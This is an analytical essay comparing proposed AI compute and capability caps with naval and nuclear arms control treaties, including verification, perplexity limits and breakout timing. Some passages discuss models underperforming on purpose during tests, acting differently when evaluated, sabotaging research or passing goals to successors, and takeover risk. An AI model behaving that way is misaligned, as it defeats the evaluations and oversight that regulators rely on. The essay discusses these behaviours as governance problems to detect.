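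The limit on clusters helps enforce the limit on runs. Sixteen H100s at full speed perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second, so they need a week to reach 10^22 and two years to reach 10^24. A developer with a cluster just small enough to stay undeclared would therefore need at least two years to complete a forbidden run. Joining several small clusters would shorten the time, so the draft counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, work on the same task or have fast links between them.

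Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Treaty and START I as precedents for setting a limit below what parties already have. Both treaties forced cuts by limiting totals, so neither fits a cap on each training run. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Scher and colleagues also cite, is a better precedent.

The draft sets no ceiling on total chips. Parties may keep the ones they have and continue running existing models, which makes the agreement easier to join but leaves a great deal of capacity for breakout. A monitored data centre with 100,000 H100s, working at 40% of full speed, could perform 10^24 operations in seven hours. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if the parties scrapped their chips and the factories that make them. They are optimistic that strong verification and a willingness to enforce the agreement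 would be enough without scrapping either. If the chips remain, a timely response depends almost entirely on how fast inspectors raise the alarm and governments act.

### A common unit for unlike chips

A chip count is a poor measure of computing power unless it is adjusted for speed. A large developer may use several generations of Nvidia chips alongside Google's and Amazon's, and some of these can do in an hour what takes others several hours. The 1922 negotiators had to agree on the definition of a ton before they could add up each fleet's tonnage, and a compute cap needs a similar definition of its unit.

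American export rules supplied one, which Scher and colleagues adopt. Total processing performance is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

989 × 16 = 15,824

Multiplying by bit length keeps a chip from getting a higher rating just because it works with shorter numbers. A chip that handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones gets the same rating for both. Dividing any chip's rating by 15,824 converts it to H100-equivalents.

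The export rules also show that chip designers adapt their products to fit under a threshold. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require a licence for selling China any chip that reached 4,800 on this scale and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, at 4,992 and 600. Nvidia then offered China the A800, which calculated just as fast but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second, and later the H800, which matched the H100's 15,824 but also had slower links. In October 2023 the department dropped the condition on links and added one on performance per square millimetre of chip. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368, just under the limit of 2,400 for a chip of its density. American cruisers of the 1920s were likewise built to their treaty maximum.

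By this measure it takes almost seven H20s to equal one H100. But the H20 moves data to and from its memory faster than the H100, and that often matters more than arithmetic speed when a chip runs a trained model rather than training one, so no single rating ranks chips correctly for every job. The MIRI draft partly allows for this by also limiting an undeclared cluster's memory, to 1,280 gigabytes. Fourteen H20s would exceed that limit, although they have the arithmetic speed of only about two H100s.

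The rules of 2022 and 2023 restricted the performance of each chip, so a buyer could make up for weaker chips by using more of them. A later rule limits total computing power. According to *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an article in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, suppliers have needed a licence since November 2026 to send chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. The article calls this a very small cluster. Running at full speed, it would exceed the threshold above which MIRI's draft bans training runs in about 15 days, which suggests how much stricter the draft is than any rule now in force.

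The November rule exempts chips that serve only "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks the next video or product to show a user. Most of the known rented capacity is in Johor, Malaysia. The firm that runs the two largest sites there gets 69% of its revenue from one customer, which ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The Commerce Department will have to decide which of that customer's chips are used only to rank videos, and any cap on compute for one purpose requires the same kind of judgment.

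### Capping the share that goes into research

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposed minimums in August 2026, shortly after the open letter from AI company employees. Under its proposal, *How to pace the US frontier*, the US government would require each leading developer to use at least 70% of its compute for inference (running finished models) for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for capabilities research. The group assumes that the safety research would also advance capabilities as much as using another 5% of compute for capabilities research would.

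Replacing a ceiling with two floors changes what auditors have to check. Most research mixes safety with capabilities, and a regulator who knows less than the company would struggle to separate them. The proposal therefore asks auditors to check that the company publishes the code and results of its safety work, with limited exceptions. A company that used this compute to improve its models would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with every competitor. However, companies may keep their best code out of experiments they have to publish, which would make the safety research less useful. The AI Futures Project suggests starting with a floor of about 5% and raising it once the exceptions work. Companies would also have to promise not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data from outsiders, because compute sold to customers could otherwise help build the next model.

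*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a direct cap on the share of compute that companies use for capabilities research. The November proposal begins with regular, audited disclosures of how each company divides its compute, then moves compute away from that research. In a hypothetical example, the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities falls from 66% to 20%, while the share that serves customers rises to 51%. The 66% includes customer traffic that the company trains on.

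Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, in which AI systems would rapidly build better AI systems, by one year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover and want governments to use it to set up something more durable. They say they published quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail. The Institute for Progress (IFP) in Washington suggests a conditional version of the idea, in which compute and staff would move to inference and new applications only after automated research passed a threshold of severe risk.

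A year may seem a small return on so deep a cut, but each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute of the last one, so giving up a large share costs less ground than one might expect. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* makes this argument and cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress that a sixteenfold advantage in compute is worth a lead of about 13 months. At that rate a cut from 66% to 15%, a factor of 4.4, would cost about seven months:

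13 × log 4.4 ÷ log 16 ≈ 7

This check is crude because it treats a gap between rival companies as if it were a cut within one company, and it leaves out the effect of slower research on later research. Still, it suggests that the one-year estimate is a reasonable size.

A cap set as a percentage also allows more compute as the total grows. If a company's compute doubles every year, 15% of it will exceed 66% of the starting amount after a little more than two years. The London limit of 16% on large destroyers did not allow this kind of growth, because the treaty also fixed each navy's total destroyer tonnage. The AI Futures Project would have the government measure capabilities and adjust the shares as capabilities rise. It concedes that a constant percentage would also provide most of the extra time early, at low capability levels, when the group would rather have it later, with more dangerous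 systems in use.

### Chips, power, records and inspectors

The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists both the amount and the allocation of compute among the things states can verify now or in the near future, but the case that they can verify the amount is much stronger.

New chips are the easiest to count because few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces them, and TSMC's most advanced machines come only from the Dutch company ASML, as MIRI's *Summary* (2026) points out. Monitors could count chips as they leave the factory, as American monitors checked missiles at Votkinsk. The MIRI draft would also require each party to register its existing clusters within 120 days, update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working ones until officials certified their destruction.

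Chips already sold are harder to find. American authorities are investigating Megaspeed, a company that has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips, according to ChinaTalk. At the 2025 price, that would be about 240,000 H100s. Officials are unsure who ends up using chips bought even on this scale, while the MIRI draft would require them to notice as few as seventeen chips. In the autumn of 2026, a bill to require exported chips to report their location was still before Congress, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*.

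Electricity use helps to find large sites. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling, and the substation and large cooling plant they require are visible by satellite. Sixteen need about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as an electric car charger. Power use also gives a rough idea of how many chips are running, but not what computations they are doing.

To check what compute is used for, an auditor needs the company's own records. Dean and Larsen would have each company log every job on its chips, with the user, the type of chip, the hours, the model and whether the output feeds into training. AI systems and staff would then sort the jobs into capabilities and everything else. The company would publish each category's share of compute, perhaps every two weeks, and a third party would audit the figures. The company would also describe about 30 projects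 from the non-capabilities category, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If 10% of the compute in the non-capabilities category really served capabilities, a sample of 30 would include at least one such project 96% of the time (1 − 0.9^30).

Once a project's boundaries are drawn, a reader of its description must still decide whether the work would make models more capable. This is harder than the task of New START's inspectors, who could recognize a warhead on sight. Dean and Larsen admit that capabilities work is hard to define precisely. They worry most about companies that misclassify it or have it done on compute outside their own accounts, and they note that both can happen without any intent to deceive.

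They consider the basic procedure too weak to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong reason to cheat. With further measures, they argue, auditors could hold the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reports 15% might be using 21%, which would remove roughly a quarter of the delay on the logarithmic calculation above. Under the August proposal, a company allowed 5% might be using 11%, more than double its limit, so the tighter cap would need a more accurate audit. As with Soviet test yields, errors that all run in the same direction do more harm than random ones. For example, a slightly too narrow definition of capabilities would make every company's report too low.

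Nobody has yet tried this kind of audit on a company with something to hide. Outside auditing of AI developers is only beginning. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the six companies in a voluntary White House accord agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 to monitor the safety of models, not the use of compute.

The MIRI draft relies more on inspectors at the site. They would examine the code and data of each run above 10^22 operations before it started, under supervision and without taking copies away. Scher and colleagues hope that chips will eventually report their own activity through tamper-resistant mechanisms, so that fewer visits are needed. They say this technology is at an early stage and could fail if nobody knew where the chips were.

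### How better methods wear down a fixed cap

If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of g every year, then after T years a training run at a fixed cap of C operations can produce a model that would originally have needed

C × g^T

With MIRI's cap of 10^24 operations, this gives:

| Yearly improvement | Worth after one year | Worth after two years | Time until worth ten times the cap |
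|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| 6-fold | 6 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 1.3 years |

In the threefold case, a lawful run after one year would match a run the size of DeepSeek-V3's that used methods from the signing date. In the sixfold case, a lawful run after two years would match one that used those older methods and well over 10^25 operations. MIRI says about 30 models had exceeded 10^25 operations by 2025, the first being GPT-4.

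Estimates of g vary widely. Scher and colleagues use 3, from a 2024 study of language models by Ho and colleagues. That study estimated that the necessary compute halves about every eight months, with a range of five to fourteen months, or a yearly factor of 1.8 to 5.3. A g of six is slightly above that range, but the study's data end in 2023, before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. On some science and mathematics tests, these models did as well as ordinary models trained with ten times the compute, according to MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. The gain is probably smaller on tasks that benefit less from long reasoning. It still matters for the choice of cap, because much of the extra compute is used in answering and does not count towards a limit on training.

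Progress also comes in jumps. Ho and colleagues credit the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with a 7.2-fold saving in compute, nearly two years' progress at the average rate. Unlike a steady threefold gain each year, a jump might give the parties very little warning that their cap was weakening.

The growth in warheads per launcher is the nearest precedent. The number of warheads on American missiles more than quadrupled between 1970 and 1979, or grew roughly 17% a year, without any new launchers. AI methods improving threefold a year would achieve the same proportional increase in 16 months.

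The two cases differ in more than speed. A missile can lift only a limited number of warheads, and SALT II could cap each type of missile at the number already seen in flight tests. Improving a training method requires no visible test, and nobody knows how much improvement is possible. The improvements may also spread. American warheads added only to the American arsenal, but a published method helps every developer, including those in countries outside the agreement.

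### Whether research needs the compute

The rate of algorithmic improvement may itself depend on compute, because researchers find better methods partly by training trial models. If those trials take a great deal of compute, a cap on research compute will slow algorithmic progress as well as training. If, for illustration, the pace of progress varied with the square root of research compute, cutting that compute by a factor of 4.4 would reduce a threefold yearly gain to about 1.7-fold. After two years, the compute allowed under a fixed cap would be less than three times as effective as it was originally, instead of nine times. If progress depends only on ideas, the cut would not slow it.

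ChinaTalk argues that having more compute helps laboratories find better methods. It cites Anson Ho of the research institute Epoch AI, who sees little reason why laboratories with less compute should find them faster. Chinese laboratories have made some famous gains in efficiency, but American ones have made far more. This evidence is weak because the American companies probably also have better researchers, so the comparison doesn't show how much of their lead comes from compute.

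The transformer suggests that a compute cap could miss important research. "Attention Is All You Need," the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, gives the training compute for its largest model as about 2.3 × 10^19 operations, less than one four-hundredth of the level at which the MIRI draft would require a report. But that figure excludes the failed attempts that preceded the final run, and many ideas that work in small models fail in large ones, which researchers discover only by training large models.

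The caps differ in how they handle this uncertainty. A cap per run allows any number of small experiments, while an allocation cap restricts all of them together. Dean and Larsen would also count the compute that runs AI systems working as researchers, so a company could not get around the cap by replacing experiments with automated thinking. The MIRI draft adds a list of approved techniques and allows only those in runs above 10^22 operations. A developer could invent a new method and try it on a small scale, but could not lawfully test it on a larger one.

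### Lowering the cap

Parties could respond to better methods by reducing the cap each year by the same factor, although scheduled cuts were the least successful part of SALT II. Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, object that laws based on compute may tie governments to an approach that adapts poorly to gains in efficiency, and propose regulating how people use AI systems instead. To allow faster adaptation, the MIRI draft lets the head of its technical body change the thresholds immediately in an emergency. The change lapses after thirty days unless the governing council approves it, and the council's first members, the United States and China, would each have a veto. Either government could therefore restore the old cap by withholding approval, and that cap would allow more capable systems each year as methods improved.

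Even with full agreement, the reductions cannot go on for long, because the clusters that inspectors must find shrink along with the cap. At a threefold yearly gain, the limit of sixteen H100s would have to fall below two after two years and to a fifth of one after four. At a sixfold gain, it would reach a fifth in two and a half years. MIRI puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, so a fifth of one has about the capacity of an ordinary home computer. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

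They conclude that the agreement must also restrict research into better methods. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, and the parties would keep track of them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

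## Capability caps as limits on characteristics

A capability cap would reduce the need to keep track of researchers, because it limits what a model can do regardless of the compute used, so better training methods don't loosen it. Microsoft may have shown why this matters in October 2026. According to Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 using less compute*, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs the company's AI division, told employees that its model was stronger than the one underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and had taken a quarter of the compute to train. The claim rests on Microsoft's internal tests. If it is right, a compute cap just below what OpenAI used would have stopped OpenAI's model but allowed Microsoft's stronger one.

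Capability caps come in two versions. A cap on all models would forbid developers from building any model above a set capability level, as the Threshold Test Ban Treaty forbade any test above 150 kilotons. A cap on research models would let developers build and sell a model above that level but not use it to develop the next one. Similarly, the Iran deal let Iran test better centrifuges on a small scale but produce enriched uranium only with its oldest type.

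Breakout could be faster under a cap on research models than under a cap on all models. To break a cap on all models, a developer has to train a new one, which takes time and many chips. Under a cap on research models, the company may already be running a model above the cap for other purposes, and a manager could assign it to research in an afternoon. The other parties would still have some time to respond, because the research has to produce results before it gives the cheater an advantage.

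Neither version limits numbers. A company could run a million copies of a permitted model as researchers, unless a compute cap stopped it.

### Pachocki's proposal and the meaning of perplexity

Pachocki's November proposal, set out in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, would limit all frontier models. He wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

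Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they train the model on a huge amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. This produces the base model. In post-training, they turn the base model into a product, for instance by rewarding it for good answers or teaching it to reason through a problem step by step.

To measure perplexity, a developer takes a text that the base model has not trained on and records the probability, p, that the model gave to each token that actually came next. For a text of N tokens:

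log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Suppose a model gave the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.4. The four logarithms add up to −3.22, so the log-perplexity is about 0.80 and the perplexity about 2.2. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.2 equally likely tokens. A lower score is better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would have a log-perplexity of 0.

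OpenAI published log-perplexities for its base models since GPT-3.5. The test text is a fixed snapshot of the company's own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The second and third columns below convert these values, assuming that OpenAI, like most of the field, uses natural logarithms. The third column is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model assigned to the actual tokens in the test text.

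| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | What OpenAI reports at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Above 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Solutions to open problems in mathematics |
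| 0.68–0.70 (expected next) | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% | Unknown |

The typical probability a model assigned to the actual next token rose by only ten percentage points between the model behind the original ChatGPT and one that was solving problems that had long stumped mathematicians. A small difference in perplexity can therefore reflect a large difference in capability, so the parties would have to measure perplexity precisely.

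Pachocki's case for a limit starts with the last row. Nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which score, so although he expects new ones between 0.68 and 0.70, he cannot say what they will be, and he thinks developers may not be testing for them. He also thinks AI could soon discover better pretraining methods. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year when the results suddenly became groundbreaking, and he thinks a similar sudden advance in pretraining research is conceivable as soon as 2027. AI would also help with safety research, but he thinks it probably wouldn't help fast enough for that research to keep up.

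He therefore proposes that developers commit not to cross a first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Further limits and milestones would follow. He adds that developers should agree on how to evaluate models in the 0.68–0.70 range by the time they first use them.

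The proposal leaves out most of what a treaty would have to contain. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki gave no figure for the first limit and no date. IBTimes Australia adds that he did not specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it.

### The reactions

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed the proposal and said the industry should seek agreement on common limits, according to The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric for setting limits and hoped that other companies would publish theirs. Microsoft published its figure after testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text, with OpenAI's permission. The model's log-perplexity was 0.819, which Suleyman described as in the same range as that of GPT-5.6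 Sol's base model. If he was talking about the same model in October, this was a more modest claim than the one he had made to employees then.

Mowshowitz, who collected many of these reactions, called on Anthropic and Google to publish their scores too. He says Anthropic prefers capability tests but has not named a concrete alternative to perplexity. He also concedes that Anthropic may have legal reasons for silence, since it had recently sold shares to the public and securities law restricts what it can disclose until 14 December.

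Mowshowitz accepts that perplexity is worth tracking but doubts how much it explains. Perplexity and mathematical ability improved over the same years, as did nearly everything else about the models, so the correlation is weak evidence that one caused the other.

### What perplexity misses

OpenAI's own graph contains the best evidence against a limit based on perplexity alone. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 has only slightly better perplexity than GPT-4, although it came out almost three years later and is far more capable. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. A perplexity limit agreed in 2023, with a small allowance for improvement on GPT-4, would have permitted almost all of that progress. Base models began to improve quickly again only with GPT-5.3, so perplexity is a better guide to OpenAI's progress in 2026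 than in the years before.

Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. The test measures the model's immediate prediction of each token, without letting it work through a problem first. It also doesn't measure what a finished model can do with tools, such as a search engine or a program for running code. Developers who reached the limit would probably put more effort into reasoning and tools, much as navies designed cruisers up to the 10,000-ton limit and kept competing in the number of cruisers. The "other measurements" in Pachocki's proposal might cover these gains, but he has not said what those measurements are.

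Perplexity scores are also hard to compare between companies, because each company's software divides text into tokens differently. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a text, and the negative logarithm of that probability is 240. If one model's software splits the text into 300 tokens and the other's into 400, their log-perplexities, which are averages per token, are 0.80 and 0.60. A required minimum of 0.70 would permit the first model and forbid the second, although they predict the text equally well.

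Suleyman suggested reporting bits per byte instead, which divides the total by the length of the text rather than by the number of tokens:

240 ÷ (1,200 × ln 2) ≈ 0.29 bits per byte

Both models then get the same score. Microsoft did not need the conversion, because MAI-2 uses the same tokens as OpenAI's models.

Auditors who measure bits per byte still have to choose a text. Pachocki grants that the ability to predict code reveals little about GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what OpenAI trained them on. Similarly, a model trained on data less like OpenAI's code would score worse on that code than an equally capable rival, so its developer could make it more capable before reaching a limit. Auditors could pick a fresh, varied text for each test, but some texts are harder to predict than others, so a score of 0.70 would represent different levels of capability on different texts. They could correct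 for this by running older models on each new text, much as seismologists needed explosions of known size to calibrate their estimates of Soviet tests.

Even OpenAI's own series may contain errors. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI progress, suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out text. The model that solved open problems in mathematics is only 0.06 away from the range where Pachocki expects unknown abilities. A systematic error of that size could decide whether a company was in breach, as a tenth of a magnitude unit could in the seismic dispute.

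Text also has some randomness that no model can predict, so log-perplexity has a floor above 0, and nobody knows where it is. If the floor were 0.60, an improvement from 0.80 to 0.76 would remove a fifth of the avoidable error, while an equal improvement from 0.70 to 0.66 would remove two-fifths. Pachocki expects smaller gains in perplexity to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor. If so, limits set at equal intervals would allow larger and larger jumps in ability.

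Perplexity has one practical advantage over most tests in that developers can track it during pretraining. They often learn what a model can do only after building it, so they could break a limit on cyber skills by accident. With a perplexity limit, they would see the score falling toward the limit and could stop the run.

### A ceiling on a composite index

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project suggested two ways to cap research models. One is a ceiling on a composite score, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from the results of many benchmarks. A company could use a model for AI research only if the model scored below the ceiling.

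A composite index includes gains from post-training, because the benchmarks test finished models. It also depends less on the quirks of any one test, and Epoch can add harder benchmarks when models get nearly everything right on the old ones. For regulation, the AI Futures Project would focus the index on risky abilities, above all the ability to automate AI research, and would ideally include some private benchmarks that companies could not prepare for. Auditors would need access to companies' internal models to run the tests.

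The group considers the ceiling more complicated than its other option, a rule based on a model's age. The United States could feasibly impose a fixed ceiling on its own only if the ceiling were fairly high, presumably because it would not bind foreign developers. If the ceiling rose over time, someone would have to decide how fast.

A company under a ceiling would benefit from a low score, so it might train its model to underperform on tests of AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this. They could train the model a little on research tasks and see whether its score jumped, since bringing out an ability a model already has is usually much easier than teaching it a new one. AI systems could also search the company's research records for signs of training to underperform. Arms controllers rarely had to worry about this problem, because a warhead that produced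 a small explosion in every test would have been of little use to its owner, whereas a model that does badly on a test can still do well at work.

The model may also behave differently during a test without anybody at the company intending it. Pachocki expects models to become better at noticing when somebody is evaluating them, and current methods of checking their alignment to become less reliable. He had already written in a September essay for OpenAI that it was becoming harder to know exactly how capable AI is.

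Measurements of overall progress differ even without deception. Anthropic's benchmarking suggests that its Mythos models started a faster trend in AI capabilities, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026, as IFP reports. If a government used an index to decide when to tighten restrictions, its decision would depend on which of the two it trusted.

IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, to draw up thresholds for automated AI research in advance and set out what should happen when a company crosses one. It thinks concrete thresholds might help people who disagree about the future to compromise, since somebody who doubts that AI will ever reach a threshold gives up little by agreeing to a limit there.

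### The nine-month rule

The other option is a rule that companies may use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. This is the AI Futures Project's best guess at a workable version.

The age of a model is much easier to establish than its ability. When training ends, the company could give an auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of the model, a short code that software calculates from the file. Changing even one number in the file changes the code. Nine months later, the auditor could check whether the model researchers were using had the same fingerprint. The company could not backdate a newer model, because it would have had to submit the fingerprint before the model existed. The Washington Treaty similarly relied on age when it let navies replace battleships after twenty years, so nobody had to assess how well an old ship could still fight.

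A fixed delay holds companies back more when progress is faster. Suppose the best models gain 12 points a year on some index. A nine-month delay would then keep research models 9 points behind the newest ones. If AI research made progress three times as fast, the same delay would keep them 27 points behind, although the rule would itself slow progress and so keep the gap smaller than that. Like IFP, the AI Futures Project hopes this will appeal to sceptics, who expect progress to stay slow and so would expect the rule to hold companies back only a little.

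The group's modelling suggests that, compared with its minimums for customer service and safety research, the nine-month rule would allow faster progress at low levels of capability and slower progress at high levels, where the group thinks time is most valuable. The rule would also delay when AI systems could sabotage research or train their successors to share their goals. Companies could sell a new model to the public before using it for their own research, the reverse of what they tend to do now, which would give the rest of society more time to adapt.

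However, the rule limits the speed of progress without setting a final cap on capability, because each new model becomes available for research nine months after its training ends, whatever it can do.

As with audits of compute allocation, the auditors' hardest task would be to judge the purpose of a computation. They would have to examine what a new model was doing and decide whether it was conducting AI research or assisting with it. If the model designs a training experiment, the answer is obvious. If it fixes a fault in software that a company uses both to serve customers and to train models, or writes text that later ends up in training data, the answer depends on how the rule defines assistance. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to make these judgments with some practice. It would like exceptions for testing, safety research and monitoring, but would give them up if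 companies exploited them. An exception for testing seems hard to avoid, since a company has to run a new model to find out whether it is safe.

The rule would also need a definition of when training ends. If every small update restarted the nine months, a company could not fix a security flaw in its research model without losing use of the model. If no update restarted them, the company could keep retraining an old model until it matched a new one. Better tools or more computing time per task can also make an old model much more capable without changing the file, so its fingerprint would still match.

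### How far a score depends on the test

The same model can get different scores on the same benchmark, depending partly on how much compute it uses on each answer. In No Priors' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026), Noam Brown, a research scientist at OpenAI, criticises the usual tables of benchmark scores because they do not account for this. A company could therefore raise or lower its model's score by changing the amount of compute used.

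Such differences could amount to months of apparent progress. IFP cites a trend in which time horizons, which measure a model by how long its engineering tasks would take a person, double roughly every seven months. At that rate, a change in test conditions that tripled a model's measured horizon would look like 11 months of progress, more than the delay under the nine-month rule:

7 × log₂ 3 ≈ 11

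The naval powers had a similar problem with ships, whose weight depended on their load, and solved it by agreeing to weigh them without fuel. A capability cap could likewise specify the software, tools and thinking time used in the test. This would make scores comparable, but a company could still use better software and more thinking time in its research. A model that complied with the cap might therefore be much more capable in use than the cap was meant to allow.

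Alternatively, auditors could use the best tools available and count the highest score they could get. This is closer to a limit on what a model is able to do, but auditors could never be sure they had found the highest possible score. Somebody may find better software a month after the test, and a model the auditors had approved would then exceed the cap without further training. Capability caps therefore still work when training methods improve, but better ways of using a trained model can undermine them. To stay effective, they would require auditors to keep retesting models, including older ones, and a way to withdraw any model that had become too capable. Withdrawal would hardly be possible if the company had already published the model for anyone to download.

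These problems are less serious for a cap set well above the capabilities of models in use, since a rough test can show that a model is far below it. Once the best models are close to the limit, the choice of test can decide whether a company has to stop, and each company has an incentive to favor the test that rates its own model least capable.

Even a perfect measurement of ability would not show how dangerous a model was. The AI Futures Project regards the pace of progress as an imperfect proxy for risk, and would ideally limit risk directly. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's work leads to an irreversible AI takeover, and the government might allow a chance of about 1% a month. A company could then build a more capable model if it could show that the model was safe, but would have to withdraw a less capable one if it caught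 that model trying to pass its own goals on to its successor. The limit would depend entirely on the assessors' judgment, however. Companies would press them for low estimates, a government could use high estimates to punish a company it disliked, and nobody could prove that an estimate was biased. The AI Futures Project would therefore leave limits on risk until last. It would start with a temporary pause, the simplest of its options, and then move to compute shares or the nine-month rule, though it might skip the pause if catastrophic capabilities still seemed far enough away.

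## Where the analogy with weapons breaks down

Some critics think it is a basic mistake to model compute caps and capability caps on treaties covering ships, missiles and centrifuges. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) calls it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that governments can count and cap. In its view, AI is a general-purpose capability, and countries compete in it by building up computing power, chip factories, skilled people and energy. Arms control was not designed for that kind of competition. McNamara (2024), writing for a Finnish research institute, reports in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* that other sceptics worry that lessons from a different field distract governments from writing rules that suit AI. Some of them add that an AI failure in national infrastructure could be serious without threatening human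 existence the way nuclear war does.

Defenders of the analogy usually make a weaker claim than the one sceptics reject. McNamara thinks the comparison has limits but is still useful, because governments facing something new need reference points and Cold War rivals did agree to reduce shared dangers while they competed. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the MIRI draft treaty, cites the precedents to show that limiting AI is not a crazy idea, since states have done similar things before. He does not claim that states already know how to limit AI. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, are more confident, and maintain that governments can constrain frontier AI development in ways that independent auditors can check.

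A general likeness between AI and weapons would not be enough to settle this. The argument from precedent is that limits on weapons worked because weapons had certain properties, that AI shares them, and that similar limits can therefore work for AI. It relies on six premises about the limited object:

1. Building a dangerous excess takes long enough for the other side to respond.
2. Nobody can copy the object or move it at once.
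3. It is separable from ordinary civilian use.
4. It does not help to produce its own successor.
5. States own it.
6. Outsiders can see its decisive tests.

Few weapons had all six properties. Nuclear material has civilian uses, for example, and nobody could judge the range of Russia's 9M729 missile from its launch canister. Negotiators could sometimes make up for a missing property with inspectors or a counting rule, but with AI they would have to make up for several at once.

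### Time to respond

A battleship took years to build, and even loading stored warheads back onto missiles takes months. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how much time a pause in AI development would leave to respond.

In the model, a leading country and a follower six months behind it both stop capability research. If the follower secretly starts again, it advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning ideas that the leader has already developed. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows down as the gap narrows, and the follower needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. In a simplified version with constant research speed:

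catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ

Here δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the speed of diffusion divided by the speed of the follower's own research at the start. With a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, u is about 3.9 and δ is about 0.13.

Both countries keep installing chips during the pause. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed rises with its square root, so after a year a secret programme's own research would run twice as fast. That halves u and cuts the catch-up time to about 8.2 months, although neither country's AI models have improved. Gan's full model, in which better AI models also speed up research, gives a catch-up time of 8.61 months after a one-year pause and 5.74 months after a two-year pause.

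A shorter window makes it more expensive to deter cheating. In Gan's example, each country values a kept agreement at 2.5, an open race at 1.0 and a breakout that the other side fails to answer at 3.2. Cheating stops paying once the chance of timely detection reaches about 32%:

0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 ≈ 2.5

Reaching 32% sooner requires more intensive monitoring. But neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race, which in this example limits monitoring to at most 0.0556 expected detections per month.

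| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Detections per month needed to deter it | Worth the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | No |

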